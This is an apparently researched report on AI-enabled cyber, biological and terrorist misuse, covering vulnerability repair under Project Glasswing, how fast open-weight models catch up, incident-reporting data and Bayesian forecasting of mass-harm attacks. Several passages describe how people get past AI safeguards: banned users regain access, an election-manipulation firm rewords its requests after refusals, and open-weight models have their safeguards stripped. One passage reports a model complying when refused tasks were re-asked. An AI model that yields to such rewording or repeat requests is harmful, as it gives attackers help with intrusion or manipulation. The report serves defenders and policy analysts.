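Project Glasswing is the largest recent attempt at early repair. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. What prompted the project was the model's abilities in tests rather than an incident, but it shows how well defenders can repair weaknesses once they know about them.

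Finding flaws turned out to be much easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the most serious findings and confirmed that 91% were real. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintained the software, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

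Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. If that average covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, it leaves out the 455 still unfixed and makes repair look faster than it was.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in open-source software by November and only 217 fixes. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Comparing all findings with fixes is somewhat unfair, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a better figure for comparison, reporting that 4,866 flaws were with maintainers and awaiting a fix, or about 22 for each one fixed.

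VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in how people judge a rival source. Its figures also appear to leave out flaws that companies fixed in their own products, and Anthropic had warned that it misses some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them. But the false alarms are a real problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders couldn't check the data.

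It is hard to say how many attacks Glasswing has prevented. VulnCheck found 442 officially catalogued flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, and attackers were known to have used only two of them. Perhaps defenders fixed the others first, or attackers would never have bothered with them. Some evidence suggests that attackers would have found at least a few. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, say they have repeatedly seen a second researcher independently discover a flaw that AI tools had already found, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Attackers with similar tools will probably find the same flaws too. The OpenSSH developers now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

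### The "limited window" letter

On 27 August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many other organisations published an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months.

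The signatories want every organisation to treat cyber defence almost as urgently as a major incident. They ask governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide model access, funding and practical help. This fits the Glasswing results, where a shortage of people to fix flaws was a bigger problem than a shortage of known flaws.

But the letter sets no deadlines and commits no specific amount of money. Several of the companies behind it build the models that create the danger and sell products that protect against it. The letter is good evidence that the industry expects the window to close, but it doesn't show that anyone will use the window well. A small hospital or water company, for instance, could agree with the whole letter and still have nobody to do the work.

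### Safeguards and returning users

AI developers can repair their own safeguards faster than they can get other people to update software. Anthropic says that after each investigation into an influence operation, it uses what it learned about the operators' behaviour to improve its detection systems. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned him, assumed he would try to return and built detection based on how he worked, which is harder to change than a name or an email address. Lessons from one small case may therefore protect against many later ones, though Anthropic doesn't publish how often these new detectors catch anyone.

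The people Anthropic bans also learn. The operator behind the chikungunya research regained access within days, and the researcher Anthropic kept off its stronger models for bird-flu work continued with weaker ones. A company that sold an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia learned from Claude's refusals what it could no longer say, so it proposed more innocent wording and kept building much the same thing.

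Changing the identity checks, or how a classifier recognises a whole class of request, is more effective than banning a user, because a ban leaves open the route the user came in by. These changes still protect only one company's models, and the chikungunya platform could already use a competitor's.

### How long defenders have

While defenders work on a repair, the models that attackers can use keep improving. If capability doubles every *d* months and a repair takes *t* months, capability will have grown by the time the repair arrives by a factor of

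growth = 2^(t/d)

If capability doubles every four months and a repair takes six months, capability grows 2.8-fold during the repair. A four-month doubling time is slightly shorter than AISI's February 2026 estimate for hacking tasks. The table also gives the result for an eight-month doubling time, AISI's estimate from late 2025.

| Time to complete the repair | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
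|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2.8 times |

Researchers conventionally keep a new flaw secret for 90 days so that the maker of the affected product can fix it. That delay looks much less safe when AI capability grows by two-thirds in the meantime.

These are doubling times for task length, so a 2.8-fold increase doesn't mean 2.8 times as much harm. Nor does it make every repair obsolete, since even a better model can't exploit a flaw that a software company has completely removed. The growth matters because more attackers can exploit a flaw before it is fixed, and they get better at finding others. It also weakens defences that detect attacks without fixing the underlying flaw. The Russian group's agents beat this kind of defence by rebuilding malware until nothing detected it.

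Developers can't monitor or withdraw open-weight models, so the time these models take to catch up with the frontier roughly measures how long defenders have before a new capability is out of developers' control. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

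The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because AISI had only a small set of such simulations. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused the short tasks but usually complied when the testers asked again.

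Suppose defenders learn about a new capability on the day a closed model launches and need six months to prepare. If an open-weight model matches that capability seven months after the launch, defenders are ready a month ahead, but if the lag is only four months, they are ready two months too late.

Defenders who wait for an incident have even less time. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in September 2025 and described it publicly in November. Its September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. Anthropic told some authorities and industry partners directly, but organisations that relied on the published report may have waited as long as nine months to learn of some methods. Tests of new models give earlier warning. AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Glasswing began.

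If the lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate can't predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later British and American test found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was the best open-weight model yet at hacking but was still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's developer had planned to release its weights at the end of July, less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared, so the gap doesn't show that the lag had grown.

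Low prices may also matter. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek was considerably less capable and might get stuck at the same point every time.

The window also closes permanently. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and they warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that such models are safe. A developer that discovers a dangerous use six months after release can improve the next model, but anyone with a copy of the old one can keep using it.

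### Limits of the inoculation analogy

The comparison between small incidents and vaccines works fairly well for computer worms. A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless version of a germ, or a piece of it, so that the body can respond quickly to the real one. Each patched computer is one fewer from which a worm can spread, so patching it also gives some protection to its unpatched neighbours. The comparison is weaker for an attacker who chooses his targets, because he can look for computers that nobody has patched.

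A repair may also protect only against the attack that prompted it, as happened with the Code Red worm. Training on past attacks can even backfire. Help Net Security reports that researchers at three universities retrained AI agents on a larger collection of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. In three of four tests, the agents became easier to hijack.

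Repairs also stop weak attackers more often than strong ones. Suppose a new safeguard stops 81 of 90 amateurs but only two of ten experts. The total number of attackers falls from 100 to 17, but eight experts remain. If only the experts could cause mass harm, that risk has dropped by about a fifth, far less than the drop in total attackers. Something like this may already be happening. Ordinary members of criminal forums found mainstream safeguards harder to get around from 2024, while the state-backed groups that Anthropic investigated kept finding ways around them.

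People tire of repeated warnings. Researchers had catalogued roughly 95,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, according to Hackaday. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in one monthly release, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Nobody at a small organisation can read about all of these, and a person who has seen hundreds of urgent notices may ignore the one that matters.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA deals with part of this problem by listing the flaws that attackers are known to have used. Only about 200 of the year's 95,000 flaws were on the list. The list is a good example of learning from small incidents, because defenders can learn from an attack on someone else what to fix first. When attackers began using a newly discovered OpenSSH flaw in November, CISA added it to the list and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. But CISA lists a flaw only after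 someone has used it, so the list can't help the first victims, and a worm like NotPetya may spread too fast for it to help later ones.

The vaccine analogy is least reassuring for biological attacks. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but there is no comparably fast way to protect people from a new pathogen. Scientists developed the Covid-19 vaccines faster than any before them, yet almost eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first approval for widespread use in a Western country. Manufacturing enough for everyone took much longer.

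Defenders also have few small incidents to learn from in biology, which is fortunate, and they can learn in safer ways. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls on materials. Toner, who says she is not an expert in biosecurity, sketches some measures that might help, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Such measures could help against an attack unlike any seen before, and governments can start on them without waiting for a smaller attack to show they are needed.

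## How much a reported incident should change a forecast

How much governments spend preparing for an attack depends on how likely they think it is. A new report of AI misuse might raise that estimate, but the size of the increase should depend less on how alarming the incident sounds than on how likely we were to hear about something like it even if an attack were unlikely.

### What a count of incidents measures

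Forecasters could simply raise their estimates whenever the number of incidents rises. But the public record contains only the misuse that somebody detected and then chose to publish:

published incidents = cases of misuse × share detected × share published

Suppose people misuse a model 1,000 times a year, and its developer detects 10% of the cases and publishes 5% of those. The public hears about five incidents. If better classifiers raise the detection rate to 20%, the public hears about ten, even though misuse hasn't changed.

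Publishing only notable cases can also hide changes in the amount of misuse. A developer that always describes its ten most serious cases will publish ten whether misuse has halved or tripled.

Each developer also sees only its own platform. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes a group that used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI to attack more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. An analyst could mistakenly count three incidents if all three companies had reported the group, or none if each had seen too little to recognise an attack.

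The largest gap is the use of open-weight models, which developers can't monitor. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have modified thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says anyone can find 15,000 of these modified models on Hugging Face. He thinks such a modification costs a few thousand dollars at most. These figures show that the models are easy to get, but not how many people use them to do harm.

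The unseen cases probably also differ from the recorded ones. Running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes expertise, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places most of the risk from them with well-resourced attackers. If these attackers, whom a forecaster most needs to know about, leave monitored platforms, developers could record fewer incidents while the danger rises.

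Boko Haram's use of AI shows how long serious misuse can continue before the public learns much about it. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, she reports that the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, work out how to use captured weapons and study failed attacks. Former members may misremember or exaggerate how much AI helped, and Juelich says none of these cases has reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack. But an analyst in 2024 who relied on developers' published cases would have missed this misuse.

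### What the incident databases contain

Incident databases collect cases from many companies and countries, but they depend heavily on news reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two-thirds came from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The monitor groups news reports into incidents. The total includes discrimination and system failures as well as misuse.

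Companies contribute very little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of the incidents with the filings that companies must make to the US financial regulator, and found that the company that supplied or used the AI system had reported fewer than 2% of them. These filings are meant for investors, so a company can leave out harm to other people without breaking the rules. Forecasters can't expect these filings to fill the gaps in press coverage.

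The dates are also unreliable. The records lacked a start date for the harm in 865 of the 1,901 incidents, so the researchers used the date in the database. A monthly chart of such incidents therefore partly shows when they were recorded, which is a serious fault in a leading indicator.

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection by filtering hundreds of millions of news articles. An article counts as an incident report only if it identifies a main actor, a type of event, an AI system and either a time or a place. This rule makes it easier to match articles about the same event, but it excludes any attack where nobody has discovered AI's role.

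Zhang and colleagues also list known faults of incident databases, including uneven coverage, uncertain facts and unclear boundaries between incidents. For example, the GTG-2002 extortion campaign had at least 17 victims, so it could count as one incident or as 17.

Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that AI incidents continued to increase in 2025, partly because of deepfake fraud and the wider use of AI agents. But ordinary use of AI also grew quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that businesses' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled that year. If incidents had doubled over the same period, the number of incidents per dollar spent would have fallen by more than half.

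Trout and colleagues therefore plot the ratio of an incident index to a usage index. They test how the ratio changes when they leave out one or two of the data series, and discuss biases in both indexes. The ratio is useful to an insurer that covers everyday accidents, but much less useful for forecasting mass harm, because a million new customers who write harmless emails would lower it without stopping any attackers.

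The worst incidents can also become more severe while the average use of AI becomes safer. Trout and colleagues think this may be happening. Their examples run from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. Those examples aren't misuse, however. Several of the contributors also work for insurers or a company specialising in AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the risk.

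Official reporting could eventually provide better counts, but few countries are ready for it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### The likelihood ratio

A forecaster can avoid relying on counts by asking how well each report distinguishes between a world in which an attack is coming and one in which it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures this:

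likelihood ratio = P(report | attack coming) / P(report | no attack coming)

Here "attack coming" means that somebody will commit mass-harm misuse within the next year. A ratio of 2 means that we would be twice as likely to see the report if an attack were coming. To update a forecast, we multiply the odds by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by a ratio of 20 gives 20 to 99, which is a chance of 20/119, or about 17%.

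The starting estimate, or prior, matters as much as the ratio. The 1% in the table below is illustrative. The 14% comes from forecasters at Sentinel, who estimated the chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion of damage by 20 April 2027. Their range was 5 to 25%. Their question also covered attacks that don't use AI, so the 14% is not a forecast of AI misuse.

| Likelihood ratio | Estimate that started at 1% | Estimate that started at 14% |
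|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 14% |
| 2 | 2% | 25% |
| 20 | 17% | 77% |

Two people who agree about what an incident means can still disagree about how worried to be if their priors differ. Surveys are one source of priors. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about AI harms of several sizes. For many questions, it also asked what they would expect if AI progressed at different speeds, which helps separate the risk that rapid progress adds from the risk that exists anyway.

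Forecasters can easily misuse the formula by treating related reports as independent. If ten reports each have a ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios gives 1,024, which raises a 1% estimate to 91%. But if all ten describe attacks made possible by the same new model, we should expect the other nine after seeing the first, so each later report has a ratio close to 1.

A lack of reports can also be evidence. Suppose that preparations for a mass-harm attack would lead to a published report half the time, and that a similar report would appear in 5% of years when no attack was coming. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 10 (50% divided by 5%) and raises a 1% estimate to about 9%. A year without a report has a ratio of 0.53 (50% divided by 95%) and lowers the 1% estimate to about 0.5%. If attackers switch to open-weight models and the chance of a report falls from 50% to 10%, a year without a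 report has a ratio of 0.95, so the estimate barely changes.

### Ranking the incidents

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for AI misuse. The ones below are illustrative, and the order matters more than the numbers.

| Incident | How often we would expect it anyway | Illustrative ratio | New estimate from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fraud | Constantly | 1 | 1% |
| Autonomous intrusion by criminals or spies | Often, by late 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
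| Failed attempt to kill many people | Occasionally | 5 | 5% |
| Hard technical step completed by an unskilled person with AI's help | Rarely | 10 | 9% |

*Routine fraud* ranks lowest because we will hear about many AI-assisted scams this year whether or not a mass-harm attack is coming. An unusual detail, such as a new way past a developer's identity checks, can be more informative than the scam itself.

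An *autonomous intrusion* was much more informative in 2025, when it was new. By the end of 2026, Google, the FBI and the Swiss authorities had all described attacks that used AI agents, so another should not be surprising. Even a surprising intrusion would be stronger evidence about the risk of billion-dollar damage than about the risk of deaths, since most intruders want money or secrets.

A *failed attempt to kill* is evidence of a motive to kill, while fraud and espionage usually are not. But some people want to kill regardless of what AI can do, and the United States had recorded ricin incidents long before chatbots existed. The ratio should therefore depend on how close the attackers came, what AI contributed and whether they can try again. Aum Shinrikyo's failed releases would have justified a ratio much higher than 5, since the cult was rich and free to keep trying. The ratio should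 be lower for a lone plotter whom the police arrest with a bag of castor beans.

A *hard step completed by an unskilled person* is at the top because it would undermine the main reason for low estimates of biological and chemical attacks, which is that the people who want to carry them out lack the skill. A failed plot is evidence about one group, but proof that AI can replace the missing skill would apply to everyone with access to the model, even if the person who completed the step was harmless.

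However, one success might just be luck. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, five of the 76 novices without AI completed the core tasks. At that rate, if 50 similar novices tried without AI, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would succeed. A story about one amateur who grew a virus with a chatbot's help is therefore weak evidence unless we know how many others tried and failed. A rise in the success rate would be much stronger evidence.

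For a forecast that covers only the next few weeks, it would be reasonable to reverse the top two, because a group that has just failed may try again before anyone else learns to use the new capability. The most worrying incident would combine both, with an unskilled person who wanted to kill many people completing the hardest step. A ratio of 20 would seem low for that incident.

These ratios apply to the chance that an attack happens somewhere. Estimating whether a particular person is dangerous requires a different calculation, in which false alarms matter far more.

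Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to seemingly precise estimates of catastrophic risk and recommends examining how a catastrophe could happen. The writers say they have no special expertise in AI, but their objection applies to any guessed ratio. The calculation can still expose a bad inference. For example, anyone who thinks a wave of romance scams should double the estimate for a nerve-gas attack has to explain why the scams would be half as likely if no such attack were coming.

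### Four years without a catastrophe

In the four years since ChatGPT became public in November 2022, nobody is known to have used AI to cause mass harm. This is limited evidence that the danger is small.

If attacks occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P(no attacks) = e^(−λT)

The highest rate reasonably compatible with four years without an attack is about 0.75 attacks a year (λ ≈ 0.75), which is the 95% upper bound. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no attacks in four years would be less than 5%.

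An upper bound of 0.75 attacks per year is not very reassuring, because at that rate the chance of at least one attack in the coming year is 53%. Lowering the bound to one attack per century would require about 300 years without an attack.

The true rate could also be far lower than the bound, which is not an estimate. The quiet years are most useful for ruling out extreme views. Three forecasters who expected 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01 attacks a year would have given four quiet years a chance of 14%, 82% and 96%. The first forecaster now looks much less credible than the others. But the second and third did almost equally well, so the record can't settle whether to expect an attack every twenty years or every hundred.

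The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful because models could do much less in 2023 than in 2026. If the rate had doubled every year, the same calculation would allow a rate of 1.6 attacks in the fourth year and 3.2 in the fifth. A rate that high is very implausible for other reasons, but the calculation shows how little we can learn about the fifth year from the early years.

### Rules that wait for harm

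The rules for reporting AI incidents put most weight on harm that has already happened, which makes them poorly suited to forecasting. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that, in most cases, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act would bring an incident to the authorities' attention only if it had caused harm.

But a developer may see a model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues argue that authorities should hear about such an event immediately if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the warning and the result. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report any case of smallpox at once, however few people are ill.

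Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon triggers immediate escalation, as do the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its model. Another criterion groups small incidents that share a root cause, so that officials can assess them together. This would apply to a jailbreak that appears first in a few scams and then in something worse.

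They then applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no international response. The last three included an alleged plot to attack people with ricin and a failure to pass on a credible warning. Both are among the kinds of incident that should change a forecast most, yet even criteria written to catch danger before it causes harm missed them. National police could still act on either, since the criteria cover only international responses. The test was small, and the people who designed the criteria chose the incidents.

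For harms that happen all the time, Gomez and colleagues recommend copying how banks deal with fraud. A bank expects some losses every month and investigates when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI misuse, this would mean ignoring the usual number of scams and investigating abnormal changes in their rate, severity or distribution. The approach fits the logic of the likelihood ratio, because an unexpected change is more informative than the usual total. It needs consistent counts from several developers, but each developer currently defines its categories differently.

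### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to work out what caused it. In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich applied this method to terrorism in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack, describe two hypothetical scenarios, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they define a major event using the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws.

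In the interview, Casper said he thinks we can predict the type of attack and the type of model used. He expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber because developers and government institutes are mainly concerned about those. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards, since a developer that combines all the best available protections can make consistent misuse very difficult.

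The best-documented cases of misuse come from Anthropic and OpenAI, because they monitor their users. If Casper is right, however, the first major attack would come through a model that nobody monitors or that its developer protects badly. Small incidents involving those models would be signs of the weakness that the attackers later use, but they are also the incidents we are least likely to hear about.

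Casper's expectation would be false if terrorists caused mass harm with a well-protected closed model. This is a fair test only if someone decides in advance which models are well protected. Otherwise, people could take any such attack as proof that the safeguards were poor, and the expectation could never be shown to be false. The expectation also looks less secure for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because Russian spies and the ShinyHunters extortionists both used Claude for long operations even though Anthropic monitors its use and bans the accounts it catches.

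His views on timing are harder to test. He says that "something's eventually going to happen" and that there are credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now. No quiet period could prove the first statement wrong, and he gives no probability for the second. He is more specific about capability, suggesting that an open-weight model might match the cyber skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Testers can check that, but a match would show only that more people could attempt such attacks.

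Casper is less certain about biological and chemical terrorism, where there is less open research and no major incident has occurred so far. Some terrorism scholars are even more sceptical. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, which appeared before the pre-mortem, argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and are based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. Juelich's interviews partly answer this objection, since they describe a very violent group's real use of AI over several years.

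Boko Haram's former members mostly described help with bombs, captured weapons and drones, but the nine predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks. They leave out the conventional attacks that Ryan Brobst, writing in Breaking Defense, thinks AI developers neglect. If terrorists used a chatbot to plan a bombing that killed sixty people, that would be mass-harm misuse, but it would not test any of the predictions.
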